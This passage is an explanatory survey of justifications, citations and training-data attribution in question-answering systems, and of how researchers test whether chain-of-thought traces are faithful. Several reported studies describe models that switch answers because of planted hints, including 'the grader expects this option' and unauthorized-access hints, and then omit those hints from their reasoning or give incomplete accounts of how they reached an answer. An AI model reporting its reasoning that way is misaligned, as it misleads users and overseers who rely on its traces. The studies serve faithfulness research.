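# Justifications, citations and training-data tracing in question-answering systems: what each reveals and how it is tested

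## What can a question-answering system show users about an answer?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer the same way. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many smaller tools that companies build for looking things up in law, medicine or their own manuals. These systems save readers the work of finding an answer among a search engine's links, but give them less to go on when deciding whether to believe it. Developers can partly make up for this by showing a written justification, the sources the system cites, or documents from the model's training data alongside the answer. Each of these is a *transparency layer*.

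### How a system arrives at an answer

Such a system is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, the *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of documents, and later rounds of training turn it into a usable assistant. After that the weights stay fixed. The model has no copy of the training documents to search. The information it can produce from the weights alone is called its *parametric memory*, and the weights contain no index linking a fact to the documents it was learned from.

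The model receives the user's question in a prompt that also contains the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. Many systems also fetch documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT works with an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific queries. Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before the final answer. In it, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results.

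Suppose someone asks "What is the diameter of the Moon?" and the system answers 3,475 km. The model may have learned the figure in training, or taken it from a web page in the prompt. The page may also have agreed with a figure the model would have given without it. The user sees the same text in every case.

### Three layers and three questions

Here is what the layers could look like for the Moon answer:

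- A *justification* is text in which the system gives reasons for its answer. It can be an explanation or a reasoning trace on display. For instance: "The Moon's mean radius is about 1,737.4 km, and doubling that gives about 3,475 km."
- A *citation* links a statement in the answer to a document that the system presents as its source. Here it might be a small numbered link to a NASA fact sheet.
- *Training-data attribution* names training documents to which the output has some connection, or on which it depended. Here it might be an old astronomy page, which the model processed during training and which contains the sentence "The Moon is 3,475 km in diameter."

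A user who asks "how do you know?" could want to know whether the answer is true, why the system gave it, or where the content came from. A human expert can often answer all three questions with one reply. For example, an astronomer who read a figure in a reference table can point to the table, which is the source of the figure, her reason for giving it, and decent evidence that it is right. With a language model, a reply that answers one of these questions can easily leave the others unanswered.

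Suppose the system fetched a page with a typo and answered 3,745 km. It could correctly explain that the answer came from that page, but the answer would still be wrong. Now suppose the model produced 3,475 km from memory, and a separate program then found a page with the same figure and linked to it. The page would be a good reason to believe the answer, even though it played no part in producing it.

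Developers offer a justification to explain why the system gave an answer. They offer a citation mainly to help readers check whether the answer is true, though many readers will also assume that the content came from the linked source. Training-data attribution addresses where the content came from by tracing it to the data the model learned from. None of the three settles whether the answer is true. Even a good citation shows only that the source supports the answer, and the source can be wrong, as with the page that supports 3,745 km because of a typing error.

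### What it means for a layer to be right

*Faithfulness* is whether a layer correctly reports what produced the answer. The justification about the Moon's radius is faithful if the model got 3,475 by doubling a radius, and unfaithful if it recalled the diameter directly and then wrote arithmetic that leads to it. *Post-rationalization* is settling on an answer first and attaching a reason or a source afterwards. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) takes two warning signs from an earlier survey by Jacovi and Goldberg: an explanation is unfaithful if it does not match the decision, or if similar inputs and outputs come with different explanations. The absence of these signs does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a model could produce the same doubling argument every time without having doubled anything.

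*Plausibility* is how convincing a layer looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The doubling argument is highly plausible because the radius and the arithmetic are both correct. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which process produced the answer.

*Support* is whether a cited document backs the statement that cites it. A sentence often makes more than one claim, so researchers break it into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. "The Moon is 3,475 km across, about a quarter of the Earth's diameter" contains two, and a fact sheet that gives only the Moon's diameter supports only the first.

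The term "faithfulness" can mislead, because people who evaluate retrieval systems often use it to mean that the retrieved text supports the answer. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating the transparency of language models, calculates its faithfulness score by splitting a response into atomic claims and checking each one against the retrieved text. A high score means that the answer agrees with the documents, but the system may have produced the answer without using them.

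*Source use* means that the answer depended on the cited document. One way to think about it is to ask what the system would have written without the document. Gemini had a button that ran a Google search for content resembling the statements in a finished answer. Google warned in a 2024 version of *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* that a link found this way is "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response." Such a link may well support a statement in the answer, but it is no evidence that Gemini used the linked page to write it.

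*Influence*, the corresponding idea for training data, is how much an output would change if a training document were absent from training or weighted differently. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes influence functions as a technique for estimating how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. Influence can be small for well-known facts. If thousands of training documents give the Moon's diameter, removing any one of them will probably leave the answer unchanged, even though the model learned the figure from documents like it.

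What a system shows users about an answer matters because people act on answers. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A justification, citation or training-data trace that is plausible but not faithful could easily lead people to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

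Researchers use the word "attribution" both for finding a source that supports an output and for finding the training data behind it. The two lines of work developed in separate fields, with different methods and tests. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first kind corroborative and the second contributive, and fit both into one formal framework. Their running example is the Moon question.

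The scheme begins with a model that receives an input x and returns an output y. An *attributable unit*, z, is a stretch of the output that calls for a source, read in the context of the question. Formally, z = (x, y, i, j), where i and j mark the beginning and end of the stretch. Here it is the words "3,475 kilometers". The possible sources s come from a domain D, which might be the web, a company's files or the training data. An *evaluator*, v, gives each pair of unit and source a score, v(z, s), for how well the source counts as an attribution for that unit. Whoever builds the system chooses a cutoff α and keeps the pairs that reach it:

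A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α}

The set A is the system's list of attributions. What the list means depends almost entirely on the choice of v and D.

In *corroborative* attribution, v compares the content of the statement and the source, and returns 1 if the source backs the statement and 0 otherwise. A strict evaluator requires the same words. A looser one accepts a paraphrase, and an even looser one checks whether the statement follows logically from the source, which most existing work tries to implement. Worledge and colleagues build on Rashkin and colleagues' intuitive test of whether a reader can truthfully say "According to this source, the Moon is 3,475 km in diameter". The domain can include any document, whether or not the model was trained on it.

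Worledge and colleagues point out that the same corroborative attributions would apply if another model produced the same output. The NASA fact sheet would support the answer 3,475 just as well if someone had guessed it at random. Corroboration therefore cannot explain why this particular model gave this particular answer.

In *contributive* attribution the domain shrinks to the training data, and v measures how important a source was to the model's output. The comparison is with a counterfactual model that learned from all the same data except s. There are two ways to make it:

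- Compare the *loss*, a number that is higher when the model gives the original answer a lower probability. A training document counts as contributive if leaving it out would change the loss on "3,475 kilometers" by enough. The methods that researchers had built by 2023 worked this way.
- Compare what the two models would actually write. If the model without the document answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document was contributive, because the original figure no longer follows from the new answer. If it answered "3,475,000 meters", the document was not contributive, since the meaning is the same.

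The paper itself proposed comparing outputs. This is closer than a change in loss to what an ordinary user means by "where did this come from?", because loss can change without changing the answer's meaning. But the comparison is coarse, since a document that made the right answer somewhat more likely without changing the output would score zero.

The two types of attribution can pick out different documents. Worledge and colleagues note that influence methods sometimes flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the question. This is a problem for someone looking for the origin of a false statement, who needs documents that both shaped the output and contain the falsehood. Corroboration, by contrast, can show that no source supports a statement, but this gives a developer little idea of how to fix the model. Worledge and colleagues argue that a legal tool needs both types, because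 lawyers must check a draft against local law, which may never have been in the training data, and know which training documents the draft borrows from.

Corroborative attribution concerns support, while contributive attribution concerns influence. Neither definition fits source use well, which is a sizeable gap for systems that search the web before answering. A web page fetched just before the system answers may determine the whole answer, but contributive attribution is defined only for training data, and a corroborative score does not measure causes. Worledge and colleagues recognise text in the prompt as another possible domain but leave its complications to later work.

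### What current products display

Most leading products now show reasoning only as a summary, if at all. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest Claude models they have to request it. In the Claude app, users can open a "Thinking" section above the response to read a summary, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. The summary sometimes breaks off early because the company's safety systems have detected potentially harmful content. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it originally made the thought process "visible in raw form" and gave trust as one of its reasons.

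OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request, according to the GPT-5.5 version of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. The guide's sample summary, for the question "What is the capital of France?", calls the answer "a well-known fact" and then discusses whether to add a hint of the city's charm. It reveals almost nothing about where the answer "Paris" came from. Google offers developers who use Gemini optional "thought summaries" and outputs only the summary. However, *Thinking*, a guide for Google's business platform, tells users of a developer console that they can view "the full thinking process".

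Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and whoever runs them can read the full raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against showing the trace to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. Most people therefore see a summary of the trace, and its faithfulness depends on whether the trace reflects what produced the answer and whether the summary reflects the trace.

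Citations are much easier to find. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine systems in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. All nine placed references inside the text of their answers. Six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. Claude gave ten references every time, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

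OpenAI and Google promise little about these links. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises them to open a source and check that it supports the answer. Google says in *View related sources from Gemini Apps* that the links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response", which may not support the response, and that some responses have no links.

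Training-data attribution is the rarest kind of information that question-answering systems show about an answer. Its main public example is OLMoTrace, a feature of the Ai2 Playground, Ai2's website for trying its open models. A few seconds after a user presses "Show OLMoTrace", the tool highlights passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the matching documents alongside (Liu, 2025, *Going beyond open data*). In November 2025, the blogger Simon Willison quoted Ai2's announcement that the tool also works with its newer Olmo 3 models and that users can inspect those models' reasoning traces.

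Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn in *OLMoTrace* that users should not read the matching documents as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it. The tool searches only after the model has finished writing, so unlike retrieval, it cannot affect the answer. It doesn't measure influence or support, but it can suggest where to look for them. For example, one of Ai2's models wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. The tool found examples containing that date from late in the model's training, and Ai2 removed such material before training a larger model.

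Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no tool comparable to OLMoTrace. Such a tool needs the complete training data, and Liu and colleagues note that the data behind modern models is often proprietary. These users also cannot see the raw reasoning trace.

Citations are therefore what most people could inspect, but they may not do so often. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing or rolling out a change that moved ChatGPT's "Sources" button into a three-dot menu for some responses. In a trial by Ouyang and Narechania, 12 students had to judge whether answers were accurate, with references in plain view. They hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time on every system. They engaged most on ChatGPT, where they clicked about 12% of the time.

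## How do researchers test whether a written justification is faithful?

A careful reader can spot some bad justifications, such as one that supports a different answer from the one the system gave. But as the Moon example showed, reading a good justification cannot establish that it is faithful.

Researchers test faithfulness with experiments, because nobody has a record of the model's actual reasoning to compare the justification with. They change the question, the justification or the model itself, and check whether the effect on the answers is what they would expect if the justification were faithful.

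### Adding a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but the models justified them on other grounds without mentioning it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions:

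1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint that favours it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the new justification mentions the hint.

The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose justification mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

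Suppose a researcher tries this on 200 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 60 of them, and 21 of those 60 justifications mention the professor. The rate is 21/60, or 35%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint had no effect on those answers, so omitting it doesn't make a justification unfaithful.

This design is strong because the researcher knows part of what caused the answer to change. Only the hint differed between the two runs, so if the answer moved to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch. A model that picks its words partly at random may also switch by chance, so many researchers turn the randomness off. The design needs a lot of runs because many hints have no effect. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 models and 498 questions, including a supposed expert's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the same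 model, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The study needed 41,832 runs to collect 10,276 switched answers.

A hint test checks only whether a justification mentions the hint, so a justification that misreports everything else could still pass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also criticizes such tests because researchers have to design each one for a particular task or shortcut. The result is also weak evidence about justifications for ordinary questions, which contain no planted hint.

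Zaman and Srivastava object on different grounds. They argue that a justification that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text cannot list everything that affected a computation spread across a whole network. To check, they generated 128 traces per question and calculated how often at least one trace in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the rate was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, extra traces made little difference. So incompleteness may account for some of the failures, but probably not all. Users also normally see only one justification, so they don't benefit if another attempt would have mentioned the deciding factor.

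### Editing the reasoning trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning trace while keeping the question unchanged. They collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and tried four kinds of edit.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
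|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | The missing sentences mattered | The model had probably settled on the answer before them |
| Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The model was relying on the trace | The model ignored the trace or recovered from the error |
| Reword the trace | The original wording may have carried information that people can't see | No sign of hidden information in the wording |
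| Replace the trace with rows of dots | The content of the trace mattered | The model did not need the content |

In the rewording test, unlike the others, a changed answer is a bad sign. The test checks whether the model's choice of words or punctuation helps it reach the answer in a way that a human reader would miss.

In one of the questions, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. The researchers used another model to insert an error into the trace, changing 24% to 20%. The assistant continued from the altered trace and got 6%, which was not an option, then chose 4.67%. It followed the trace even though the prompt still included the question with the correct figure.

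How much the trace mattered depended heavily on the questions. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues also plotted how often a shortened trace led to the same answer as the full one, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer wherever the trace stopped. The algebra problems scored 0.44 and the easiest science questions scored 0.02.

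The dots did not improve accuracy over answering with no trace. This is evidence against the idea that a trace helps only by letting the model compute more before it answers, whatever the words are. Reworded traces led to about the same accuracy as the originals on almost all the question sets, so the exact wording did not seem to carry hidden information.

A trace may be faithful even if editing it leaves the answer unchanged. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion model did. On addition problems, models relied less on the trace when the sums were easier. This is probably because a capable model can often answer an easy question without writing anything down. But the steps it then writes could still match the ones it took internally. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and treat each edit as a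 way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied the simplest version of this test to newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 school maths problems. Each model answered once with reasoning and once with only a number, and a reasoning trace counted as faithful if the two answers differed. Mehta notes that this shows whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it was sound, and that asking for only a number may itself change how the model works. Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when Mehta drew five traces per problem instead of one. The score is the share of individual traces that pass, so drawing more of them shouldn't change it much. The rise seems more likely to come from a quirk of the measurement than from a gain in faithfulness.

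A changed answer shows that the model used the altered trace, but it doesn't necessarily show that the original trace described how the model would have reached its answer. The model may simply follow an error inserted into the trace.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation of a model's answer ought to help people predict its answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test called *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. The researchers then ask the model about penguins. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the earlier explanation misled the reader about how the model handles such questions.

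For each explanation, a language model writes a set of related questions. People read the explanation and predict the model's answers, skipping any question that the explanation doesn't bear on. Two scores come out of this:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions on which a prediction was possible

generality = 1 − the average similarity between those questions

If an explanation allows predictions on eight new questions and six are correct, its precision is 75%. Researchers also measure generality, because a very narrow explanation is easy to get right. For example, "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer kinds of question than "Humans do not consume meat".

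GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of roughly 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in a Muslim-majority country, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer did not do substantially better than explanations written after it. Precision also did not correlate with how correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

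To check the method, Chen and colleagues forced the model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can at least detect an explanation unrelated to the model's behaviour.

A precision of 80% is hard to judge without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore test people first without the explanation and then with it. If the share of correct predictions rose from 70% to 80%, the explanation would have added only ten percentage points.

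People also disagree about what an explanation implies. Given a model's explanation that monkeys don't outlive humans because their average lifespan is shorter, some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others did not. Agreement between annotators was 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on a second task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

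The deeper limitation is that this test measures how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, and an explanation can do that without being faithful. If a model usually answers "yes", many explanations that imply a "yes" will predict its answers correctly even if they had nothing to do with them. A faithful explanation can also lead readers to predict the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, and then answers that pigs can't. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, its explanation may be faithful, but readers who know that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that they can.

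### Changing the model itself

Deleting a fact from a reasoning trace does not delete it from the model's weights. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argues that trace editing therefore can't establish whether a justification matches what the model relies on internally. Their method removes the information from the weights instead.

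The model first writes a trace and an answer. The researchers split the trace into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model for a few rounds to make that sentence less likely, adjusting only one type of layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts. Then they ask the copy the original question and tell it to answer without writing a trace. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful. They count a trace as faithful if at least one of its sentences is.

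Retraining could also change answers simply by damaging the model. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues asked each altered copy 20 other questions from the same set, and on average at least 94.8% of those answers stayed the same. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points. These results make it reasonable to attribute a changed answer to the missing information.

Across four small models and four question sets, unlearning a step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed the answer more often than adding a mistake to the trace did. The researchers regard the figure as a lower bound. An unchanged answer could mean that the step was unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have been able to reach the same answer another way.

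They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer, in a sample of 100 cases. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the model's answer depended on those steps. By this measure, the steps that look important to a reader are mostly not the ones the model's answer depends on.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test that does not change the model's weights. Researchers identify concepts that are active inside the model both when it answers directly and when it processes the trace. They then subtract those concepts from the model's internal activity and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. A large drop suggests that the concepts in the trace also support the answer, while a drop near zero provides little evidence of this.

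Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use them on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. They also apply only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. That excludes the questions a model gets right only when it writes out its reasoning, which may well be where the trace affects the answer most.

### Do the tests agree?

Zaman and Srivastava gave other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. At least 80% of traces had failed to mention the hint in every combination of their three small models, three question sets and three hints. But when they replaced those that failed with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. At least half of that model's traces that could be given the unlearning test passed it.

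These results don't really contradict each other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that an answer can depend on a trace that omits important information from the prompt. A trace can also contain enough information to reach the answer without having played any part in producing it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make a whole trace worthless. But for a user who wants to know why the system chose option C, a trace without the hint still omits the deciding factor.

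The choice of test also matters to developers who want to improve their models. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do better on particular faithfulness tests. Training on one trace-based test did not always improve results on the others. Training on tests that involve the model's weights gave more consistent gains across both types of test.

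### Testing the tests

Ideally, researchers would check a faithfulness test on justifications they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava create such cases by editing one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

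A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The *diagnosticity* of a test is the share of pairs in which it does:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests, including the four trace edits, a version of the hint test that inserts random words, and a prediction test. All of them often failed to beat random guessing. This is worrying, though the set-up was somewhat artificial. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting the false facts into the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the model's. The scoring formula also counts a tie as a failure, which puts tests that give only a yes or no at a disadvantage. Tests with graded scores did better.

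In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had two human experts label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from four models answering questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Of the 790 traces with a correct answer, 185 were labelled unfaithful. Shen and colleagues then tested how well 11 automatic methods identified the unfaithful traces, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The method that inserts mistakes scored between 15 and 67, depending on the model and the subject. Having a strong language model read and judge the whole trace worked better, with scores between 42 and 79.

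The experts' labels don't show that a language model judge is the best test of faithfulness. The experts, like everyone else, couldn't see the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for visible warning signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, and discarded the cases on which they couldn't agree. A language model that reads the same text for similar signs will tend to agree with them. Both could miss an unfaithful trace with no visible flaws, like the doubling of the Moon's radius.

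### What counts as a mention?

Even the simple fraction in the hint test depends on a judgement, because someone or something has to decide whether each justification mentions the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young took the 10,276 switched answers from *Lie to Me* and had three automatic classifiers make that decision:

- A list of 38 text patterns, which looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
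- The same list, with a panel of three language models voting on the cases it missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, with the task of judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The biggest disagreements were over hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave a rate of 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, describes a careful analysis of the chemistry, and ends with "I also arrive at B." The text patterns count this as a mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent work.

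Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems to fit better if faithfulness means correctly reporting what produced the answer. The model gave a different answer before the hint was added, so a trace that presents the professor's opinion as a coincidence is misleading about the cause. A stricter classifier isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Young had no human labels to compare the results with, and Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes the more lenient classifier. For example, it counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as acknowledgement of a metadata hint.

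The choice of classifier can change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range, and warns against comparing rates from studies that used different classifiers.

Developers have not settled on a common method either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that they publish results from a set of tests that includes hints, edits to the trace and rewording, since each can detect a different failure. It found no leading developer that had done so as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness results, but each measures and reports faithfulness differently.

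## What do the justifications of current models reveal and leave out?

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, but the trace can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

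### How often do models mention a hint?

Some of the switched answers in tests like this may have nothing to do with the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a hint pointing to the correct option, those 16 would have looked like switches caused by the hint. Anthropic corrected for random guessing, but METR notes that the correction doesn't account for a model ruling out one or two options and then guessing.

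Young's *Lie to Me*, which supplied the 10,276 switched answers in the comparison of classifiers, found higher rates on 12 open models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models were not reliably better. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, flagship models from late 2025 or early 2026, scored 73.1% and 68.3%, below the older DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%.

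The kind of hint also mattered a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Share that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
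| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The gap could be even wider within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 96.4% of the hints about the grader but only 24.2% of the expert opinions. Young concludes that models mention rule-breaking more readily than social pressure, but this depends partly on the classifier. When Young used text patterns first and had the panel of language models judge only the traces that matched none of them, the expert opinions had the highest rate of the five.

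Rates for the same model also differ between studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different way of judging whether the model mentioned a hint. Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Users may therefore be least likely to learn about a hint when it led the model to the right answer.

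In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025, using only hints that pointed to wrong options. In the 1,908 trials with an ordinary request to think step by step, the responses mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4, 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are much lower than Young's, but the two sets aren't comparable because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint.

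Mehta also tried to get models to report hints more often. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to only 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and models followed the misleading hints more often. On 220 trials with no hint, 68.2% of responses appeared to report one. Some of these false reports may come from the classifier, which searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and so could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report.

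When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta's interpretation that models see the hints and choose not to report them goes too far, because the question was leading and the models could still find the hint in the conversation.

### Does a trace explain the answer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is not enough to explain an answer, because it may not identify what caused it. They set four requirements for a faithful explanation:

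- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer results from the stated reasoning, and not from something else that the reasoning covers up.
- *Completeness*: the trace includes every factor that was critical to the answer. It doesn't have to include every internal calculation.
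- *Soundness*: the steps meet the proper standards for the subject, such as the rules of logic or the law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three requirements, because if a model reasons badly, a faithful trace should contain the bad reasoning. For this reason, Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call all four requirements jointly necessary.

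They illustrate causal dependence with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may work through the geometry correctly, then copy the 32 into its last step without citing that line. The false line then determines the answer, even though the geometry appears to be the reason for it.

Researchers tested one justification without planting a hint in the prompt, by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which covered sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method but an incomplete account of what it had done.

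Barez and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is likely to persist, because a trace is a single sequence of sentences, while a language model does many calculations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes at once. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and estimate that 217 relied on traces as accurate accounts of the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

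Barez and colleagues conclude, more moderately than their title suggests, that a trace can be a useful explanation, or part of one, once other methods have confirmed that its steps affected the answer. One objection is that this standard is too strict, since people also misreport their reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that researchers can examine a model's internal activity in a way they could not examine a person's thoughts.

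Zaman and Srivastava defend traces against the charge that they merely rationalize an answer the model has already settled on. They took traces that didn't mention the hint and split the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted option into two parts:

direct effect = P(question with hint, original trace) − P(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = P(original question, trace written with hint) − P(original question, original trace)

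The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The trace written with the hint present therefore still affected the answer after the researchers removed the hint, so it was not pure post-rationalization.

But this offers a user little reassurance, because these traces carried some of the hint's influence without revealing it.

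### When does a model need its trace?

METR's main experiment tested whether traces become more informative when a model needs them. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Each answer was a whole number, which made lucky guesses very unlikely, so a model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

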